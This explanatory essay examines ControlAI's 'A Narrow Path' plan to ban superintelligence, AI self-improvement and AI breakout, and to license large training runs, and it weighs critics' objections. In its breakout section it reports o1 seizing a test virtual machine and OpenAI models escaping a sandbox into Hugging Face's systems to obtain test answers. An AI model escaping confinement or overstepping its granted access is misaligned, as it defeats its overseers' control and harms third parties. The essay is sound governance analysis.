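# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan to license AI and permit only bounded systems

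## What is A Narrow Path, and what problem is it meant to solve?

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024. It calls for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, and to use that time to set up international oversight and develop a science that would let engineers predict what an AI system can do. The plan uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks, and sometimes AI that surpasses all humans combined. Most other AI would stay legal, though developers of the largest systems would need a licence and a few kinds of system would be banned.

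ControlAI is a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers, drafts bills and runs media campaigns about the risks of AI. According to its *About Us* page, it is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax category open to non-profits that lobby. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it. The group is small for such an ambitious plan. In March 2026, ControlAI (2026) reported that its team had fewer than 15 people and had briefed 279 lawmakers.

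Miotti had sketched parts of the plan a year before it appeared. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, argued that voluntary commitments from AI companies were an insufficient response to the risk of extinction. They proposed, among other things, a multinational consortium for advanced AI and a global cap on computing power. Miotti also worked at the time for Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He announced the longer plan on 7 October 2024 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many AI safety researchers post. Two colleagues announced it with him under the usernames davekasten and Tolga (presumably David Kasten and Tolga Bilge, both of ControlAI). James Newport, a former head of policy at ControlAI, also lists himself as a co-author. David Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, a write-up of a webinar he chaired on the plan, names Miotti as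 lead author. The plan is meant for policymakers, so it proposes laws and institutions and contains little advice for laboratories.

In their announcement, *A Narrow Path*, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) assumed that AI could cause human extinction and asked what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years. They added that the result should be stable, and that countries should reach it by agreement, because they see dangers in one power imposing it on the rest. In an October 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti described the exercise as imagining every measure in force and asking whether you would expect them to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. Measures that only help "on the margin" do not meet that standard.

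*A Narrow Path* also said that its authors had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem. There is now another such plan. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal from six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Why developers discover abilities afterwards

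Miotti's worry starts with how developers build current AI. Programmers spell out each step of ordinary software, but a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random, and an algorithm rather than a person adjusts them during training. The network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the algorithm measures the error and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions on new text, the network predicts well and has also picked up abilities that no one specified, such as translation or programming.

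Engineers cannot identify those abilities by inspecting a network's weights. In practice they have to try the network out, and they find only what they think to try. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that such systems are "grown" more than designed (ControlAI's own term is "found systems"), and that developers may still be discovering new abilities a year after they finish testing.

Gus Docker, who interviewed Miotti, asked why scaling laws, the measured regularities in how a network improves as developers add data and computing power, are not enough. Miotti answered that they are observations without a theory behind them, and that they forecast the wrong thing. They predict that a run ten times larger will produce a stronger system, but not at what size the system will write software as well as a professional or become good at persuading people, which a regulator would want to know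 before the run begins.

Computing power is nevertheless the best available proxy for ability, and much of the plan relies on it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text, so a network with 100 billion weights (10¹¹) that reads 10 trillion fragments (10¹³) needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The speed of a machine or data centre is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a brief for the White House office that was then preparing an AI action plan, proposes that developers need a licence to train above 10²⁵ FLOP and that data centres need one to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

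Miotti concedes that the stand-in is imperfect. When researchers found a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, they got much stronger systems from the same amount of computation. OpenAI's o1, new at the time of the interview, gained ability by computing for longer while it answered, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

A licence is permission that a regulator must grant before an activity becomes lawful, and the regulator can refuse it or attach conditions. Without a licensing law, a company may train any system it can afford to, and the authorities react if harm follows. In its 2025 brief, ControlAI proposes that applicants for a training licence submit detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be unacceptable, so the developer would have to show in advance that it can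 manage the risks.

### The three phases

Phase 0, called Safety, consists of laws and regulators that individual countries should set up immediately to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It includes the plan's bans and licences. Miotti insists that it would not freeze the rest of the field. Even without superintelligence, he expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour at current rates, and to transform work and education within five to ten years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an allied non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, said in its *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it was sceptical of any moratorium with a set length and would prefer a halt until humanity is ready, though it welcomed a term of decades instead of months. The disagreement matters for the plan's later stages because the 20 years could end before the science is done.

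Phase 1, Stability, addresses a weakness in Phase 0. A government that restrains its own companies while rivals press ahead will come under pressure to give up, and national bans could unravel one after another. A Narrow Path therefore proposes an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It also proposes a joint laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development), where member countries would do work too risky to leave to private firms. At Wood's webinar, a listener objected that an international settlement may come too late if one or two states or companies gather enormous power during Phase 0. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that he was not sure the plan ruled out overlap between the phases. He said governments could begin work on Phase 1 early, as long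 as the pause came first.

In Phase 2, Flourishing, A Narrow Path calls for a theory of intelligence and a "metrology of intelligence", a measurement science that would place AI systems and humans on a common scale. Miotti compares intelligence to temperature, which people could feel long before anyone could measure it. With such a scale, regulators could find the level at which AI becomes able to overpower people and set the legal limit some way below it, as engineers set a bridge's load limit below the load that would break it. Developers could then build what the paper calls transformative AI, systems that automate a great deal of labour but remain tools under human control.

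### The four safety conditions

Phase 0 aims at four conditions. A critique on a personal website, *Note 1* (2024), sets them out as follows:

1. A ban on using AI systems to improve other AI systems.
2. A ban on systems that can break out of their environment, meaning the computers and networks to which their developers confine them.
3. No unbounded AIs. An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot show in advance what it will not do.
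4. A cap on how generally intelligent an AI system may be, set low enough that none becomes superhuman across general tasks.

Only the fourth condition rules out superintelligence directly. A Narrow Path includes the others because, it argues, a direct limit would probably not survive without them. One of these is a ban on AI self-improvement. No one can yet measure general intelligence, so a regulator has to enforce the limit through something measurable, chiefly computing power. An AI that is good at AI research could find ways to get far more ability out of the same number of operations, faster than human overseers could follow. A cap on computing power would then no longer limit ability. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the ban is a "necessary condition" because self-improvement makes every other defence trivial to defeat.

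Breakout leads to the same result in a different way. Miotti compares a system that can break out to a prisoner who can open his own cell. Inspectors can examine a system, and officials can order its shutdown, only while they know which machines it runs on. Once it moves elsewhere, the licence and the shutdown procedure apply to a computer it has left.

The ban on unbounded AI supports the other rules because certifying that a system cannot escape or improve its successors requires knowing what it can do. Nobody knows this about a network whose abilities are discovered only after training. Miotti argued that if developers cannot state the limits of a system's abilities, every other assumption about the system fails too.

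This is a good argument for treating the conditions as a set, but it is stronger for extreme cases than for ordinary ones. A system that redesigns itself overnight would make a cap on computing power meaningless, but a programming assistant that saves a researcher an hour would not, at least not by itself. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that companies were already using their models to speed up their engineers. *Note 1* finds the second and third conditions reasonable, and possibly the fourth, but calls the first extreme. It argues that the first condition adds protection against only two dangers: an accidental runaway, whose likelihood experts dispute, and malicious actors who use AI to build dangerous models faster, whom governments could stop better by other means.

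The critique does not consider that, without the first condition, the fourth would have to hold while AI systems sped up the search for better algorithms. A cap on computing power is weakest against algorithmic improvement, so regulators would need to test general ability directly. A Narrow Path includes a first attempt at such a test, which compares AI systems with human remote workers, but leaves a mature science of testing to Phase 2.

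ControlAI has kept all four, and its 2025 brief restates them as prohibitions that a regulator could enforce even for models too small to need a licence.

### A check of the introduction

After the announcement, a LessWrong reader checked whether each factual claim in the plan's introduction was supported by sound reasoning or a reliable source. The reader concluded that about half were accurate. The reader itemised four of the claims, two of which passed.

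One of the two claims that failed was that recent history shows people can create AI to rival humanity. Its footnote cited a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test in March 2023. The reader thought the claim was probably true but the source was useless as support. The other relied on "reasonable" estimates without giving a source for them. The reader accepted the claim that AI companies speak of superintelligence as a matter of when, not if. Another commenter disagreed, because both sources use hedged phrases like "could arrive" and one is an essay that an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity. The reader also mostly accepted the claim that scientists, company heads and political leaders acknowledge a risk of extinction, but objected that a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI falls far short of recognition by the US government.

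Four claims are too few to support a percentage. The reader also rated the paper about equal to other writing in the AI policy debate, and found that many claims in the next few passages lacked support too, but thought this forgivable if the later parts supplied it. The check stopped before the three phases, so it provides no evidence about whether a licence would stop a dangerous training run or whether the four conditions would hold. It does count against the premise. A Narrow Path asks legislators to assume a risk of extinction and accept very large sacrifices because of it, and a sceptical legislator would look first in the introduction for a reason to do so.

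## What does the plan forbid outright?

A Narrow Path would prohibit every developer, licensed or not, from building superintelligence, letting AIs improve other AIs, or building an AI that can break out of its environment. It would also ban unbounded AI, but a developer could avoid that ban by supplying evidence of a system's limits. ControlAI's later brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, words the bans differently and would let national regulators revoke an offender's licences, delete its systems or pursue criminal charges.

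### Superintelligence

The ban on superintelligence is the purpose of the plan but also its least specific rule. ControlAI's later brief says that AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Speaking more loosely to the Future of Life Institute, Miotti also described superintelligence as smarter than any human and as smarter than most humans combined. Those are very different limits. A system that does most office work better than a typical employee might break the brief's rule and be nowhere near smarter than most humans combined. Miotti's argument depends on the low limit, because he thinks an AI as competent as a person could do AI research much faster than people do, and that the danger therefore begins at about human level.

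Other supporters of the same ban define superintelligence differently. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a later ControlAI article by Leahy and Alfour, limits the term to systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill, also includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

The plan bans such systems because nobody knows how to control them. Docker asked Miotti why the usual method would not keep working, since ChatGPT already seemed helpful and well behaved. In that method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. Miotti compared it to raising an animal you don't understand with candy and a stick. The trainer sees how the animal behaves in their presence, but not what it has learned or what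 it will do elsewhere. In *AI #84*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) similarly thought current methods were mostly good enough for current systems. He expected them to fail for systems more capable than people, which would be far outside the conditions in which anyone had tested the methods.

Miotti expected superintelligence within three to 15 years of the plan's publication, between late 2027 and 2039. The early date came from a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the late one from the possibility that larger training runs would stop bringing gains and progress would depend on better algorithms. A 20-year ban would outlast both. Miotti did not put much weight on the exact figure, because he thought governments would find even the longer period tight.

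The ban does not cover systems that are superhuman at one thing. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins better than any person, and Miotti uses it as a model of what AI should be. Leahy and Alfour say that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, is already superhuman at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but they classify it as a "precursor" to superintelligence. They define precursors as all the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building superintelligence, including computing power and the AI systems now in circulation.

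Leahy and Alfour think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system would first threaten the government of the country that built it. They don't want a country to ban precursors alone, since its rivals would gain a military and economic advantage. For precursors, they prefer an international agreement that takes effect only when enough countries have joined. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 plan, under which each country should immediately prohibit AIs from improving AIs, because the models that now write code for AI researchers are precursors by Leahy and Alfour's definition. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would also restrict precursors in Britain before any treaty exists, so it is unclear how far ControlAI would now want one country to restrict them alone.

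Breaches would be hard to recognise. Mowshowitz pointed out that legislators would have to define general intelligence, measure it and enforce a limit on it. Waiting for an obvious case wouldn't work either, because ControlAI says a finished superintelligence would already be beyond control. So regulators would depend on the cap on computing power and the other bans.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that regulators should restrict what AI systems control and what knowledge they can reach, and worry less about how intelligent they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence, which would make withholding information an unreliable safeguard. The paper argues that limits on control would still work even if Bostrom is right. But they would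 work only if the system couldn't get around them, and Miotti wants a ban on breakout because he doubts that the limits would hold.

Docker also asked Miotti about the complaint that a worldwide ban would give governments authoritarian control over technology. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and that this has nothing to do with totalitarianism. That answer is fair for superintelligence, which hardly anyone could build by accident or in private, but it is less convincing for the ban on AIs improving AIs, which would affect the daily work of ordinary programmers.

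### AIs improving AIs

A Narrow Path forbids any AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs" (quoted in *Note 1*). ControlAI's later brief is stricter, dropping "major" and ruling out any AI that improves or builds another, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The brief also lists "autonomous self-improvement" among the capabilities to prohibit. That phrase is much narrower, since it would cover a system that rewrites itself without instructions but not an engineer who asks a model for code.

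The ban is mainly meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the cap on computing power. Leahy and Alfour illustrate the risk with an example from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and an equivalent model now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. Some of that saving must come from cheaper chips, so the number of operations fell by less. Still, if algorithms became 100 times more efficient, a developer could get from 10²³ FLOP what used to take 10²⁵, and would stay far below the level at which ControlAI wants a licence. People made most of the progress since GPT-2 at human speed. The plan's stated aim is to keep the feedback loop of AIs improving AIs "slow and supervisable", and ControlAI fears that it would be neither if machines did the research.

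Salib (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reason as humans to fear a more capable system, even one that resulted from its own improvement. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume and that regulators should concentrate on other risks. His argument is about what an AI would choose for itself, so it is less reassuring when a company's engineers assign research to a model that does what they ask, which is the usual arrangement today.

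ControlAI keeps the ban narrow by limiting it to "found systems", meaning software produced by mathematical optimization, such as a trained neural network, rather than written line by line. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the rule stops found systems from improving other found systems. People may still improve AI and use handwritten programs to optimize other handwritten programs. Ordinary training should also stay legal, because people wrote the short program that adjusts a network's weights.

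Miotti and the plan sort some particular cases as follows.

| Use of AI | Treatment |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 considerably helps to develop GPT-5 | Banned |
| A language model trains itself by optimizing its own parameters | Banned |
| An AI tool transcribes a meeting about AI development | Allowed |
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, corrects typos | Allowed |
| An AI writes trivial functions | Allowed |
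| Nvidia uses AI to design chips | Allowed |
| An OpenAI researcher uses a language model's code to improve OpenAI's systems | Unclear; Miotti would leave edge cases to the courts |

Allowing chip design is surprising, since better chips make every AI developer more productive. Miotti gave no reason for it. One possible reason is that chips are physical objects that regulators can count, so a limit on computing power can account for gains from better hardware but not from better algorithms.

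The last case is both the hardest and the most common. Miotti described a spectrum on which the danger grows as people delegate more of the work to machines they don't understand. He wanted companies to have protocols against full recursive self-improvement and to teach their staff that it is dangerous, but he did not offer a test that an inspector could apply to a particular piece of work.

*Note 1* criticizes this gap and predicts that the line between major and minor contributions will be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. One of its examples is a function for hyperparameter search, which tries many settings for a training run and keeps the best. A programmer might call such a function trivial, but its only purpose is to make a model better. The other example is a programmer who lets Copilot draft each function and then edits it. The programmer could have written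 all of it alone, only more slowly, and it is hard to say how much time Copilot must save before its contribution becomes major. The critic also expects AI companies to fight this rule harder than any other, because it obstructs their main activity, and would prefer a less demanding plan built around tests of whether developers can keep a system under control. Mowshowitz similarly asked whether Claude and o1 already count as AIs that can improve AIs, and what should happen when people copy and paste code from them.

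One of the plan's authors replied to the critic under the LessWrong announcement that the definition of found systems limits the ban to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most innocuous software untouched. The critic asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, since optimization produces their weights too. If so, the critic said, the rule was still fairly onerous.

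The critic is right about this. The definition does protect a great deal of conventional software that a carelessly written law might have covered. But every current language model and coding assistant is a found system, and so are the models that researchers use them to build. A regulator can use the definition to determine which tools the ban covers, but the complaint was about how much help those tools may give, and the reply doesn't address that.

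### What compliance would require in 2026

AI does much more of this work now than when the critic wrote. Leahy and Alfour say that people use AI for a majority of software development tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found in a 2026 report that with each new generation of models, AI companies hand over more research tasks that people used to do. It cites findings from Anthropic, covering eight months, which suggest that the company's models have quickly become good at open-ended tasks from its technical staff. These tasks have no clear specification, and the model has to think of several approaches and choose among them.

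A model that decides how to tackle a research problem has a major role in the research on any ordinary reading. Code is harder to classify. Anthropic sells products as well as training models, and the plan wouldn't stop its model Claude from writing a billing page. A regulator would first have to separate the company's product code from the code that trains the next Claude.

Anthropic would then have to stop using Claude to design, code and analyze experiments that improve its models. Switching to an older or weaker assistant would not help, because that would be a found system too. Engineers could still use AI to correct typos and write trivial functions, but they would have to write the rest of the code themselves. The more of this work a company has already handed over to AI, the more the ban would disrupt it.

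The regulator would also need to decide whether code that Claude has already written may stay in use. It would need access to records of what employees ask their models to do, because a researcher who asks a model to fix a training script looks like any other customer. A large training run is fairly easy to notice from outside because it takes up a data centre and uses a lot of electricity.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback loop ControlAI fears is forming. According to IFP, Anthropic's models now clearly outperform people given the same amount of time at one research task, speeding up the training of an AI model. In a more open-ended AI safety project, with five to seven days each, the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates from a simple model that AI will do over 99% of AI research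 and development tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have named 2028 as the year for full automation.

The evidence that AI is improving faster as a result is less clear. Anthropic's own measurements show a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but as of August 2026 the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in its independent tests. ControlAI would not want to wait for clearer evidence, because it argues that people could not keep up once the acceleration began. Legislators would therefore have to impose a large and certain burden before they had the evidence for its benefit.

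IFP proposes a later and milder intervention. Its starting point is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found "pace" vague and proposed a definition. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as running existing models for more customers, building applications, or making further automation safer.

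Below the thresholds, Claude could go on doing research. IFP expects that even a paced version of automated research might improve AI much faster than it improves today. IFP also wants any policy to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, and ControlAI's proposed regulator might well fail that condition because it could delete systems. But IFP has not said where the thresholds should lie, or how much time policymakers would have to act if progress stays exponential, the situation ControlAI worries about most.

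A threshold could still fix the weakest part of ControlAI's ban, the term "major role". The term would be much easier to enforce if it meant that AI leads more than a stated share of research, provided that someone can measure the share. IFP thinks that policymakers are currently poorly equipped to measure changes in research automation, and that private studies by AI companies are not enough. It recommends that companies publish how far they have automated research and that Congress legislate for transparency about the risks. A regulator enforcing ControlAI's ban would need the same information.

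### Breakout

ControlAI's later brief forbids AI systems that can escape their designated environments. It also forbids AI systems from accessing outside systems or networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator judges the degree or scope of access "unsafe by design". More limited access is still legal with permission.

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the burden of proof should fall on the company. He said developers should never set out to build a model that can break out, and should design each model's environment to prevent it. If they discover that a model has the ability, they should remove or constrain it, and if they can't, the model should not exist. He wanted outside inspectors to decide what counts as breaking out.

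Docker wondered whether any of this needed a law, since no company wants to lose control of its own model. He gave the example of a hedge fund whose trading system exceeds its limits and leaves the fund in legal trouble. Miotti agreed that companies want to keep control but thought competition would override that interest. A model with access to everything can solve more of its owner's problems, so each company has a short-term reason to grant more access than is safe.

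Miotti gave a then-recent example of a breakout, from OpenAI's September 2024 report on its tests of o1. One test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the contestant has to get past a computer's defences to find hidden text. A fault made the challenge impossible to solve as intended. As Miotti tells it, o1 gained control of the virtual machine running the test (a simulated computer inside a real one), started a new environment there and solved the challenge in it. It crossed one boundary but did not leave the server. Miotti acknowledged that people disagree about whether this was a breakout, but it had come sooner than he expected.

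A similar but larger incident occurred in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The LessWrong post *stable systems have stable outputs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused" on a hacking test and took the answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test. As with o1, the models were pursuing their assigned task, and the shortest way to finish it was to leave the test environment.

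Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have also reported recent cybersecurity incidents. IFP sees these incidents and OpenAI's as evidence that leading companies already have trouble monitoring and controlling their new models.

The Hugging Face incident was clearly a breakout, since the models left their test environment and entered another company's systems. The o1 case is harder to judge because it depends on whether o1's designated environment was the virtual machine or the whole server. Developers would have to state this before a test begins. A rule against escaping might also miss a model that already has an internet connection, since it has no barrier to break through. An advantage of ControlAI's wording about outside systems and networks is that it could cover that case.

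### Able to escape, or escaping?

A ban on breaking out would be fairly easy to apply. Both of OpenAI's cases left evidence that an inspector could use to decide whether a developer was at fault. But the rule would take effect only after an escape, when the system might already be out of reach. To comply, a developer would have to predict how a model will behave, and tests can mislead. In a thread that Mowshowitz reprinted, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe. Engineers test probes thoroughly on the ground, but some still fail, because the tests can't exactly reproduce conditions in space and nobody can repair a probe after launch. Likewise, a model that stays inside its environment during a test may behave differently once its circumstances change.

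ControlAI bans the ability to break out of an environment, which avoids having to guess what a model will do. But that ability depends on the environment as much as on the model. Mowshowitz observed in 2024 that existing AIs were already close to being able to break out of a sufficiently unprotected environment. If the rule means that a model must be unable to escape from any environment, no model with real skill at finding software flaws can satisfy it, including those that help defenders repair them.

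A developer has a better chance if the rule means only that a model must be unable to escape from the environment it runs in. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that a superintelligence can get round an obstacle quickly only if it finds a flaw, has the information and access to exploit it, and acts before anyone responds, all of which depend on how the particular system is built. The same should be true of confinement, because engineers can remove flaws, restrict access and watch for attempts without making the model less capable.

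They can't easily show that they have finished. Even if a test finds no way out, the environment may have a flaw that the testers, or the models they used, missed. Today a regulator could probably reasonably demand, at most, a certificate for one model in one environment, issued after independent testers have tried hard to get out, with a new test whenever the model or the environment changes. That would be a much stronger rule than a ban on the act alone, although it falls short of the guarantee that Miotti asked for.

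Even a secure environment works only while the developer keeps it closed, and customers pay for models that can use the internet, email and other software. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, calls the idea of boxing advanced AI "rather quaint" because companies are making every effort to connect their models to the internet. It adds that a superintelligence could affect the world through its answers alone, for instance if people asked it to invent a technology and then built something they did not understand. Mowshowitz also expects many people to set AIs free deliberately. ControlAI addresses this with its clause on authorised access, which lets the regulator decide what to allow. Depending on how strict it is, the regulator could prohibit most of the AI agents now on sale or approve them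 all.

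## What makes a system bounded, and what would prove it?

ControlAI has defined a bounded AI in two ways, and some systems would be legal under one definition and illegal under the other. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a developer should be able to say before deployment what a system will and won't be able to do under stated conditions. If the developer can't, the system is unbounded. ControlAI's brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* instead describes unbounded AIs as "AI systems for which there are no safety cases". ControlAI uses "safety case" to mean a robust argument for why an AI won't use capabilities that a regulator treats as dangerous or unlawful, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

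Miotti defines a bounded system by what it can do, while the brief defines it by what it will do. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses every request to explain it would fail Miotti's test for that ability, because its developer can't truthfully say that it is unable to help. It could pass the brief's test if the developer had a good argument that it will keep refusing.

The brief also makes boundedness depend on the available argument, not just the system. Suppose nobody can explain in March why a model is harmless, a researcher finds a convincing argument in June, and a critic finds a flaw in it in September. The model would go from unbounded to bounded and back with no change to its weights. Two companies with identical models could get different verdicts if only one had kept good records of its training data. Miotti's version is somewhat similar, since it depends on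 what a developer can predict. But anyone can check a prediction about abilities by trying the system, whereas the robustness of an argument is a matter of judgement.

This follows because ControlAI puts the burden of proof on the developer. Its rule requires the developer to show that a system isn't dangerous, whereas a law that only punishes harm after the fact requires the authorities to show that a product was. A harmless system that nobody understands would therefore be illegal under ControlAI's rule. Other industries already use this presumption. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise. They accept that if nobody can make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI system, nobody should deploy it.

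### The classifier, AlphaFold and the model without chemistry

Miotti gave three examples of systems whose limits a developer could show.

| System | Claim | Evidence | Step from evidence to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network that looks for cancer in scans | It can't hack other systems, write or run code, or improve itself | It trained only on cancer images, can output only text and has no access to anything that executes code | A system can't act through a channel it doesn't have |
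| AlphaFold | It can't do anything outside protein folding | It handles only proteins, outputs only their structures and has no other tools | The format of the output limits what the system can express |
| A general model trained without chemistry | It can't talk about chemistry | The training data contained no chemistry, and the model has not derived any from the rest | A model can't know what it has neither read nor worked out |

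The argument for the cancer network is the strongest. If the network can answer only "malignant" or "benign", each scan yields one bit of information, and no setting of the weights could turn that bit into an attack on the hospital's computers. The argument works even for a found system because the developer doesn't need to understand the weights. Miotti's own description is a little looser, because he lets the network output text. Free text can contain code, so the developer would have to rely on the training data instead. Restricting the output to a fixed list of labels would avoid this problem.

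None of this shows that the network is good at finding cancer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, a narrow model whose high accuracy in internal tests proved misleading. A bounded system can still harm patients by being wrong. ControlAI would presumably leave that problem to medical regulators.

Miotti was slightly more cautious about AlphaFold, saying its developer could not be 100% certain but could give a very confident estimate. The output format rules out hacking and persuasion, but not everything on a regulator's list. A protein structure might help someone design a toxin, and biological weapons are Miotti's standard example of a capability of concern. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases may be useful for biological design tools too, although these are narrow. AlphaFold's developer would also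 need an argument about how much its predictions would help an attacker.

The third example is the only general system, and Miotti said that such a guarantee would be enough proof. The guarantee requires two different pieces of evidence. An auditor could in principle check the training data for chemistry, but would have to search trillions of fragments of text for a subject that turns up in recipes, detective novels and warning labels. The auditor would also need evidence that the model has not worked out any chemistry from other material, and engineers cannot read what a model has learned off its weights. Experiments would have to show how well data filtering works. Even a perfect filter would not keep chemistry from the model, because a user can paste a chemistry textbook into the conversation and a model with internet access can find one.

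*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formalizes this problem by defining a set of capabilities as safe if nothing forbidden follows from combining them. Suppose anyone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ also gets a forbidden capability, *f*. Then {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are each safe, but {*u*₁, *u*₂} is not. In the chemistry example, *u*₁ could be skill at following technical texts and *u*₂ access to a chemistry library.

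The proof is a counterexample, so it shows that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but not how often they do. In the same framework, every subset of a safe set is safe. A regulator could therefore let an approval stand when a developer removes a capability or tool. If the developer added one, the regulator would need to review the whole system again, even if it had already approved the addition by itself.

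### Can a general system be bounded?

Docker suggested that "unbounded" meant general, as opposed to narrow systems like AlphaFold. Miotti disagreed. He thinks developers could bound general systems in principle, though no one has done it, and he made a partial exception for the extreme case of "God-like AI". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists as an open question whether anyone can predict what a superintelligence will be able to do. For less extreme systems, Miotti hopes for progress in interpretability (working out what a network's internal numbers represent) or for new ways to design and train models.

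In practice he asks for less than a full account of what a general system can do. For each capability of concern, the developer would have to demonstrate, by any method that works, that the system won't provide it. This is more achievable, but it gives up part of his original argument, which was about abilities nobody knows of. A demonstration about biological weapons and nuclear secrets doesn't cover abilities that no regulator has listed.

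Miotti wants AI development to work like ordinary engineering. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone builds it, and the designers of a nuclear plant work out how it could fail and with what margin. If they worked as AI developers do, he says, bridges would not stand and power plants would explode all the time. The comparison is fair about calculating before building, but it understates how much engineers already know. They have a theory of loads and materials, and they can measure a bridge's load in tonnes. AI has no comparable unit. Some users of an AI system will also search for its weaknesses, which drivers don't do when they cross a bridge.

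*Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), a Conjecture post by the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi, makes another structural comparison. Buttresses hold up a cathedral because they have to withstand only some reasonable range of force, but Shimi argues that no number of buttresses is enough against a force with no known limit. He calls the danger "unbounded atomic optimization", where optimization means pushing the world towards a chosen set of states. Optimization is unbounded if it is finite but has no known limit, and atomic if nobody can in practice interrupt it before it finishes.

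One of Shimi's examples is an order to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice current production. The target is modest, but if the order also demands near certainty of success and no later fall in production, a sufficiently powerful system could keep working to guarantee the result long after it reached the target, for instance by rearranging the world so that people could not interfere. Shimi gives three reasons why people might be unable to stop it: computers act faster than people, developers give up understanding their systems in exchange for performance, and stopping may require agreement among many parties that profit from continuing.

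Shimi thanks Connor Leahy and an "Andrea Motti" (presumably Miotti) for discussing the ideas, so the plan's use of "unbounded" may well come from this post. But the meaning has shifted. Shimi wanted to limit a system's effects on the world, and his definition suggests doing this either by knowing the limit or by keeping the ability to interrupt. ControlAI's definition of boundedness covers only the first, and its brief deals with shutdown separately.

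*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, combines the two again. It describes a space in which each capability is a dimension. Some combinations of capabilities would let a system cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. The post aims for a "Goldilocks zone" of systems that fall short of those combinations but can still deliver much of what people want from superintelligence. It calls the existence of this zone a conjecture.

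For each system, the developer would specify how far its effects are bounded and how far people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its intended domain. The system counts as bounded if these four values are enough to infer that deploying it won't cause unacceptable damage. The less certain the developer is about the bounds, the stronger the means of interruption must be.

This is more useful to a regulator than either of ControlAI's definitions because it requires the developer to name a domain. It also distinguishes a model from the larger system around it. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can extend what the model does, while monitoring can restrict it. ControlAI's brief refers only to "AI systems", so it is unclear whether a developer would have to make the case for a model or for every product built on it.

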